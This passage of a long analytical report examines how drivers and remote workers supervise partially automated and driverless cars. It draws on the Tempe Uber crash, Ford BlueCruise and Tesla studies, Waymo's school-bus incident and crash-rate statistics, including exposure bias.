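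The German car industry's association commissioned the project, and its members want to sell hands-free systems. A more basic limitation is that the comparison changed two things at once, since the hands-free cars monitored the driver's eyes and the hands-on cars monitored the driver's hands. The result is a good argument for gaze cameras, but it doesn't show that letting go of the wheel is harmless, because a car that monitored the eyes and also required hands on the wheel might do better than either.

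BMW researchers Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested how quickly hands-free drivers could take the wheel on public roads in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Twenty people drove hands-free near Phoenix, Arizona, while a trained safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with a warning and once without. In the 18 drives with usable video, people put their hands on the wheel and began steering within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and they were faster with a warning. Nobody lost control, although some steered so sharply that the safety driver helped to steady the car.

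The safety drivers triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention. The experiment therefore shows that attentive people can recover from a steering error with their hands off the wheel, but not whether they stay attentive. A drift is also easier to notice than a car that fails to slow down, because the driver can see and feel it at once. In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 participants said that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving. Seven of those eight had never used partial automation. They had reacted just as quickly as everyone else, so a good reaction in a test is weak evidence of what a driver believes.

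*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) cites other experiments, in which people steered sooner and made smaller corrections if their hands were already on the wheel. In another experiment it cites, people who had been driving hands-free strayed further from the centre of the lane when they intervened. The difference may be small enough for an attentive driver to compensate for, but a distracted driver at motorway speed has little time or room to do so.

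Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may not make them do it. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners who used one of four systems. Ford's and General Motors' systems allow hands-free driving on some roads, while the Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey did not. Yet 30% of Tesla owners and 33% of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time, compared with 30% of General Motors owners and 33% of Ford owners. Many owners misunderstood the rules. Among Tesla owners, 45% thought the system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, while 46% of Ford owners wrongly thought BlueCruise was not designed for extended hands-free driving.

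### Letting the driver steer too

Reminders come after a driver's attention has lapsed. An alternative is to give drivers a reason to stay involved. The main proposal for doing this is cooperative steering, in which the car keeps helping to centre itself while the driver makes small adjustments within the lane. For example, a driver overtaking a lorry can move over slightly to leave more room, and lane centring stays on. In a non-cooperative system, the same movement switches it off. The argument for non-cooperative systems is that they avoid mode confusion, because it should always be clear whether the driver or the car is steering.

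In their survey, Mueller and colleagues compared owners of two cooperative systems, Ford's and Nissan's, with owners of two non-cooperative ones, Tesla's and General Motors'. The owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In one video, the road was empty. In another, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the truck and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

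Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel when passing the steady truck, and 48% less likely when passing the swerving one. There was no meaningful difference on the empty road. These owners were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

These percentages make the differences sound larger than they are. With the swerving truck, about 10% of owners of non-cooperative systems said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5% of the others. At least 89% of every group said they would be holding it. The survey also relied on what people said they would do while watching a video, whereas the IIHS month-long studies found many drivers doing things that few would admit to in a questionnaire. Because people choose their cars, Ford and Nissan buyers may also differ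 from Tesla and General Motors buyers in ways other than how often they drove hands-free, which Mueller and colleagues adjusted for.

Most owners in all four groups believed that their system was cooperative, including those whose system switched off whenever they steered. If the design affects behaviour, it must do so without people noticing it. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller plausibly suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to switch the system back on each time. The owners' beliefs also weaken the argument for non-cooperative steering, because a design that most owners misunderstand does little to prevent mode confusion.

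Cooperative steering alone can't keep drivers attentive. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes had it, and neither driver was using it. The NTSB thinks it helps most when the driver must hold the wheel and the car centres itself a little imprecisely, because the driver can then feel that the system is imperfect. Such a system could be hard to sell, since most owners in the survey said they would rather leave the steering to the car.

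### The recall of two million Teslas

The largest attempt to improve monitoring in cars already on the road began in August 2021, when the US road-safety regulator began investigating Autopilot because Teslas had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. The regulator later widened the investigation to other crashes. It found that in 59 of the crashes the drivers had had time to act, as in San Antonio, because the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

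In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis, but it sent out a software update over the air that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autopilot's steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

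The regulator closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash. The regulator was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

Two million cars will have some crashes under any system, so further crashes don't prove that the update failed. Judging whether the crash rate fell requires knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. But the IIHS study of Tesla drivers gives reason to doubt that the update worked. Its volunteers responded to reminders faster over time but paid less attention between them, and an update that mainly strengthens the reminders could have the same effect. Suspensions may work better because drivers want to keep using the system, but one driver in the IIHS study was locked out 12 times in a month.

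### What regulators and testers now require

Euro NCAP has the toughest published criteria for driver monitoring, and the NTSB used them to judge Ford's system. The NTSB's own recommendations cover the same weaknesses but do not specify thresholds.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP, for a top rating | NTSB recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s | Alerts timed to minimise looking away |
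| Repeated short looks | Not counted | Alert after 10 s in total within 30 s | Alert required, no figure given |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated looks | No figure given |
| Looking at a phone in front of the road | Not distinguished | Must detect phone use | Must distinguish |

Euro NCAP's criteria are voluntary, so a carmaker can sell a car that fails them. European Union law, however, has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The car must monitor the driver's gaze and give warnings during both manual driving and partial automation. Including manual driving makes sense because a driver who switches the automation off can still pick up a phone.

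Many countries outside the United States also apply UN Regulation 171, which covers partial automation. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and to escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026. Popa reported that the Dutch authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how well the monitoring performed or what the authority considered good enough. An EU-wide vote on the system was due in October.

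In the United States, no federal standard sets how well a monitoring system must work, and public pressure comes mostly from ratings. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects something like a phone in the driver's hands, and whether drivers can fool it. Of 14 systems, none was rated good, one was acceptable and 11 were poor. The NTSB noted that both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise, the system in use in the two Ford crashes, favourably compared with its competitors.

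The NTSB first asked for a federal standard in 2020, recommending that the regulator and SAE International develop it together. According to the regulator, SAE International showed little interest. The regulator told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write a standard alone, and presented early research results that November. In letters dated 14 April 2026 that requested replies within 90 days, the NTSB (2026) asked the regulator to require adequate monitoring in new cars with partial automation, and asked Ford to fix the three weaknesses that the crashes had exposed. It also asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is in use, and to tighten the speed settings. The recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so existing cars could remain unchanged even if Ford accepts them all.

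Better braking may save more people than better monitoring in crashes like these two, because it doesn't depend on the driver. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must come on, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. By its figures, the lower speed would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

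## Do trained or remote supervisors do better than ordinary drivers?

There is little sign that training alone prevents complacency, though a company could argue that it is a problem with untrained customers, since most people in the studies so far were car owners or volunteers. In the best-documented case, a trained test driver had a television show streaming on her phone when her car killed a pedestrian. The remote workers who help driverless cars have an easier job in one respect, because they don't have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. But they can give wrong answers, and too many cars may need them at once.

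### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At about 10 pm, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman on a test route in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, and the car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact using data from the car and its cameras.

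| Time before impact | How the software classified her | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | |
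| 2.6 s | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Car detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 s | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | | Operator turns the wheel |

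The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object and predicted that she would stay still or follow the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crossing, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians.

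Uber deliberately suppressed the braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

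The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

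Uber had given her three weeks of training, which included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had earned a performance bonus.

### The operator's failure and Uber's design

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time in experiments, 2.7 seconds, falls within that range, so even an attentive operator might have stopped too late. However, Uber required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have helped them respond faster. Even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

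The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing laboratory research on how people monitor reliable systems. But she had set up the phone before the drive, so her attention didn't just drift. She seems to have decided the car didn't need watching, perhaps because so many earlier laps had gone well.

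In automated mode, Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and didn't depend on her. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The standard braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was Volvo's own and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests also found that the standard car could avoid a pedestrian dummy or slow down considerably.

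A more attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact. The car's ordinary emergency braking would probably have done the same, even with the operator looking at a phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

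### What helps test drivers?

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for making notes. The driver lost a second lookout and a reminder to do the job properly, and now had to look away from the road to make notes. Two people can distract each other by talking, but a colleague's presence would probably discourage a driver from streaming a television show throughout a shift.

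Uber already had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It usually checked the footage only after someone reported a possible violation, so it may have missed many more.

When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators again. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. A system like this could have detected the driver's 26.5-second look away from the road in Tempe, more than 23 minutes before the crash.

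Uber also replaced its limit of ten hours of driving a day with a limit of four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. This is a sensible precaution against fatigue, but the Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. The NTSB also ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped her either.

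These measures could plausibly help, but the NTSB did not test their effects. Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and reactivated Volvo's emergency braking. Because of these other changes, nobody could tell how much of any improvement in its safety record was due to more attentive operators.

### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

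Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with human safety monitors in about a dozen cars. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put the total at 14 crashes in about eight months. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and Fortune (2026) concluded that humans were four times safer.

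That comparison is unreliable because the mileage is an estimate and the two crash counts may not include the same kinds of minor collision. EVwire put the average speed in 17 incidents up to March 2026 at 5.9 mph and blamed other drivers for many of them, including a bus driver who clipped a mirror.

Electrek reported that all 17 of those cars had a monitor on board, so monitors don't prevent every crash. To estimate how many they do prevent, researchers would need to know how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

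Tesla has since removed monitors from some of its cars, but the results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In July 2026, it reported more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the earlier rate, the cars would have had six or seven crashes in that distance. The software may have improved or the routes may have been easier, but "notable" could also exclude low-speed bumps, which made up many of the crashes in the earlier count. The distance is also short enough that cars that crashed at the rate of Tesla's human benchmark would have about a 19% chance of covering it without a crash.

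Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August. In November, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than mileage.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

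When nobody in the car is supervising it, any human help has to come from a remote worker. In remote driving, the worker steers, accelerates and brakes while watching video from the car, whereas in remote assistance the car's software keeps driving.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote workers. Six, including the lorry company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), said their workers do not drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its reply, a worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move a stuck car out of a dangerous position.

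Workers have crashed even at that speed. In July 2025, one drove a robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. Electrek (2026) described a third crash, in Houston, and noted that nobody can calculate a crash rate because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its workers take over.

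Delay is a particular problem for remote drivers because they steer using video that is out of date. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, and the driver's command then takes more time to reach it. Tesla, the one company that allows remote driving, gave no figure for its delay.

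Waymo's cars request remote help with questions that range from simple ones, such as whether the cabin is clean, to difficult ones, such as how to get around an obstacle. The car's software stays in control while it waits and, according to Waymo's reply to the senator, usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Otherwise, the request goes to an available worker certified for that type of question.

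The signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between the car and a worker in the United States, or 0.25 seconds if the worker is in the Philippines. At 35 mph, the car moves 2.3 metres during the shorter delay and 3.9 metres during the longer one. The worker needs more time than that to look at the scene and reply, so the whole exchange takes seconds. A worker who has not been following the car has to understand the scene from its cameras and other data. Bainbridge's plant operators also had to make sense of a situation they had not been following.

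The worker then answers the question or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. In one example from Waymo, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. This safeguard works if the car's sensors can detect what is wrong with the advice, but it is much weaker when the car has requested help because its software can't interpret what the sensors detect.

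### The school bus in Austin

This weakness may have contributed to an incident in Austin at about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signalling this way. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

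Three cars on the other side of the road then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane beside the Waymo, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

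The car had stopped correctly, and the human's answer led it to break the law. Asking a human was still reasonable, because Waymo's software had a poor record with school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB is also investigating a later pass, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

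It isn't clear why the worker said no. The worker may have misread the image, had a poor view, or been misled by the sight of other cars driving past. The senator's office asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but licensing and delay both seem unlikely explanations, since the worker was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

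Remote workers can also help after a crash. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a worker in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen substantially, but called the figures a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. That is partly fair, since some requests, such as a question about a dirty seat, have nothing to do with safety. But the public also doesn't know how often answers from remote staff change what a car does, or how often those answers are wrong.

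Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so the total number could have risen or fallen.

Waymo says it recertifies its remote-assistance workers every six months, checks a sample of their answers and suspends their certification immediately if they make a mistake. An outside auditor confirmed that its practices follow an industry standard for remote assistance. Aurora reports 12-hour shifts, while the shuttle company May Mobility reports shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published an error rate, so there is no way to tell which approach works better.

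### When many cars ask at once

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This is enough only if the cars need help at different times. The number of requests waiting after a given time is roughly:

Queue = (requests per hour − answers per hour) × hours

The table uses Waymo's numbers of cars and workers, but the request rates and answer times are invented. In the normal case, each car asks for help twice an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds.

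| Situation | Requests per hour | Answers possible per hour | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 6,000 | 8,400 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Twice as many requests | 12,000 | 8,400 | 600 | About 4 minutes |
| Twice as many, each taking a minute | 12,000 | 4,200 | 1,300 | About 19 minutes |

On a normal day, the workers in this example have plenty of spare capacity. If the number of requests doubles, they fall behind within minutes, and harder requests make the delay much worse. In practice, the queue might grow more slowly, because some cars would resolve the problem without help and others might not send another request while waiting.

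A power failure can cause such a surge in requests when it knocks out traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco, because many cars meet the same problem at once. A low average rate of requests therefore offers little protection. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tracks how busy its workers are and can bring in more of them, transfer requests to another centre or take cars out of service. Aurora designs its lorries to pull over safely if nobody answers. One vehicle pulling over causes little trouble, but hundreds of robotaxis waiting for answers in the same part of a city could block the streets to other traffic, including ambulances.

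## Does automation with a human backup reduce crashes, and should it be sold?

Nobody has convincingly shown that partial automation prevents crashes. The best independent studies, of older Nissans and BMWs, found no benefit that researchers could attribute to it. Tesla reports a large benefit from its newest system, and most of that benefit remains after adjusting for road type. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the miles driven with it on may differ in other ways from those driven with it off.

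### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

Most cars with partial automation also have separate emergency features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. To find out what partial automation adds, researchers have to compare cars that have both with cars that have only the emergency features.

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with and without partial automation (IIHS, 2024). Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, those with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, made no further difference. Among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, cars with the emergency features had 13% fewer of these claims, or 25% fewer if they also had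 adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no further significant reduction.

Insurance claims include many car-park bumps that partial automation could not prevent, and they don't record the type of road. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied the same models using police reports from 17 US states. She counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She looked at motorways and, as a check, at roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use these systems. If the automation was preventing crashes, the benefit should have appeared on motorways and mostly disappeared on the slower roads.

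The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant emergency feature. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer (0% to 45% fewer) | 43% fewer (20% to 59% fewer) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0% to 44% fewer) | 31% fewer (7% to 49% fewer) |
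| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had these crashes about a quarter less often. The differences were at least as large on slow roads, so something other than the system, about the cars or their owners, probably explains much of them. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

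Cicchino could not compare rear-end crashes for BMWs, because the cars with cruise control or partial automation also had better emergency braking. The better braking may explain the large drop in claims for BMWs with cruise control.

IIHS's David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Ford describes BlueCruise in similar words (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*).

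### Why these studies can't settle it

The cars in these studies are old. Their systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and, as Cicchino acknowledges, don't represent what Nissan and BMW sell now.

Low use also makes any effect hard to detect. In a Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had the automation on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for 20% of motorway miles, and those miles are otherwise as risky as the rest, halving the crash rate while it is on would cut the car's overall motorway crash rate by only 10%. Raising the crash rate by half while it is on would increase the overall rate by 10%, and the BMW results are consistent with either change.

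Other studies add only a little evidence. Leslie and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. This is encouraging, but less hard braking doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, since braking hard sometimes prevents one.

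The evidence for emergency features is much stronger. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. The largest package included forward and reverse automatic braking and adaptive cruise control, but no lane centring. It was associated with 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. A carmaker can therefore do a great deal to prevent crashes without asking anyone to supervise a car that steers itself.

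### How a useless system can look safe

The main statistical problem is exposure bias, which arises when people use automation on safer roads than the ones where they drive by hand. In this invented example, cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in cities, with or without automation.

| | Share of miles on motorways | Share in cities | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
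| Automation | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 |
| Manual driving | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 |

Automation appears to cut crashes by 54%, although switching it on changes nothing.

Comparing motorways with motorways and cities with cities removes this error. But the same error can occur within each type of road, because a driver may use automation on a clear afternoon and switch it off in heavy rain. Analysts can adjust only for recorded conditions. Goodall (2024), whose work Cicchino cites, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller difference in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

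### Tesla's figures

In 2026 Tesla reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles on Full Self-Driving, compared with one for every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. Much of this eightfold difference has nothing to do with the automation. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives about 2.2 million miles per major collision for Teslas driven by hand with emergency features, and 855,000 for those without them. Teslas on Full Self-Driving therefore went about 2.4 times as far per major collision as hand-driven Teslas with emergency features.

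The US average is also a rough baseline. Tesla estimates it from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, but for its own cars it counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla acknowledges that such differences could skew the average in either direction.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence prepared for European regulators, allows a better comparison because it separates types of road. It defines a major collision as one that triggers an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor one changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds without triggering a restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

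The table shows major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manual figures are for Teslas with emergency features.

| Type of road | Share of miles, Full Self-Driving | Share of miles, manual | Collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Other main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
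| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads combined, the collision rate was 61% lower with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. Some of that difference is exposure bias, because the two were used on different mixes of roads. Manual drivers would have had about 753 major collisions if they had driven the same distance on the same mix of roads as Full Self-Driving, at their own collision rate for each type of road. Full Self-Driving had 382, which is 49% fewer.

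A difference of 49% is still large. If the system had no benefit, the manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as the automated miles on the same type of road to explain it. That is possible, since Tesla says it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The Full Self-Driving figures also cover only cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, while the manual group is broader.

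Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, has raised similar objections to Tesla's public reports. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he argues that Tesla probably undercounts its own crashes relative to the human baseline. He also points out that fatality rates on roads that Americans call highways can differ by a factor of five or more. The European evidence partly answers this second objection, because its highway category includes only roads with limited access.

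The five-second rule may also favour Tesla. If a driver takes over in a difficult situation and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual driving. Yet Merat and colleagues found that steering can take much longer than five seconds to settle after a takeover. US regulators require a report if the system was on within 30 seconds of a crash, and Tesla could easily publish its rates using that window.

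The first European results also appear to favour the system. Between 10 April and 26 July 2026, Tesla recorded no collisions in 41.9 million motorway kilometres on Full Self-Driving, according to EVwire (2026). Manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million. At that rate, eight or nine collisions would be expected in 41.9 million kilometres. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but these drivers, too, chose when to use the system.

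*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an academic review, calls Tesla's statistics "useful early signals" that need careful adjustment for exposure and a fairer baseline. That seems right. The statistics are a good reason to take a possible benefit seriously, but they can't show how large it is.

Exposure bias can also make a system look worse over time. Motorhead reports that the share of Full Self-Driving miles driven away from motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the collision rates in the table, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7%, even if the system became no more dangerous on any road.

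### Why US crash reports can't rank carmakers

Since July 2021, US carmakers have had to report serious crashes involving partial automation to the road-safety regulator. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and nine filed fewer than ten each.

Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its crash reports began with that data. Ford's data programmes were not set up to detect such crashes and did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the one in Philadelphia from NTSB investigators about a month later. A carmaker's low crash count may therefore only mean that it has a poor way of finding out about crashes.

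Even without those that began with automatic reporting, Tesla would have about 415 reports, four times as many as any other carmaker. Its customers may drive many more miles with the automation on, or the system may crash more often per mile. It's impossible to tell which from the reports, because carmakers don't have to state how far people drove with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked the regulator to require this, without success.

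Monthly totals have the same weakness. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 Tesla crashes with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, but this doesn't show that the risk per mile rose. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out how much redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about individual crashes.

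The NTSB wants the regulator to require that new cars have a system that notifies the carmaker of reportable crashes. This would make crash counts more comparable, but ranking the driving automation systems would also require knowing how many miles each one is driven on each type of road.

### Should carmakers skip the human backup?

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up on systems that need a driver to take over after a trial with its own employees, and worked on cars that need no driver. In 2012 it lent the employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to watch the road at all times. They knew that cameras were filming them, but one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone, according to the project's monthly report for October 2015. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that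 others had put on make-up or fallen asleep.

Google did not publish how many employees behaved this way, so its account is anecdotal, but later studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers support it. The best argument for Google's decision is that improving the car doesn't solve the problem, because drivers check a reliable car less. Removing the driver's role also forces the company to handle every failure itself. Waymo's driverless cars now have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

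The strongest reply is that keeping supervised systems off the market until driverless cars are available everywhere could lead to many avoidable deaths. Driverless taxis still serve only some cities. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, according to early estimates that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cited in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*. If supervised systems prevented even a small share of such deaths, they would save many lives in the meantime.

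But this argument holds only if supervised systems prevent deaths, which is disputed. Carmakers can also sell automatic braking while they wait.

### The case for supervised systems

Tesla argues that regulators should judge the car and its driver together. This is a good argument, because a car that is less safe than a human driver when unsupervised can still be safer than one when a human supervises it. As an invented example, suppose that people driving by hand crash twice per million miles, and the car would crash ten times per million miles if nobody intervened.

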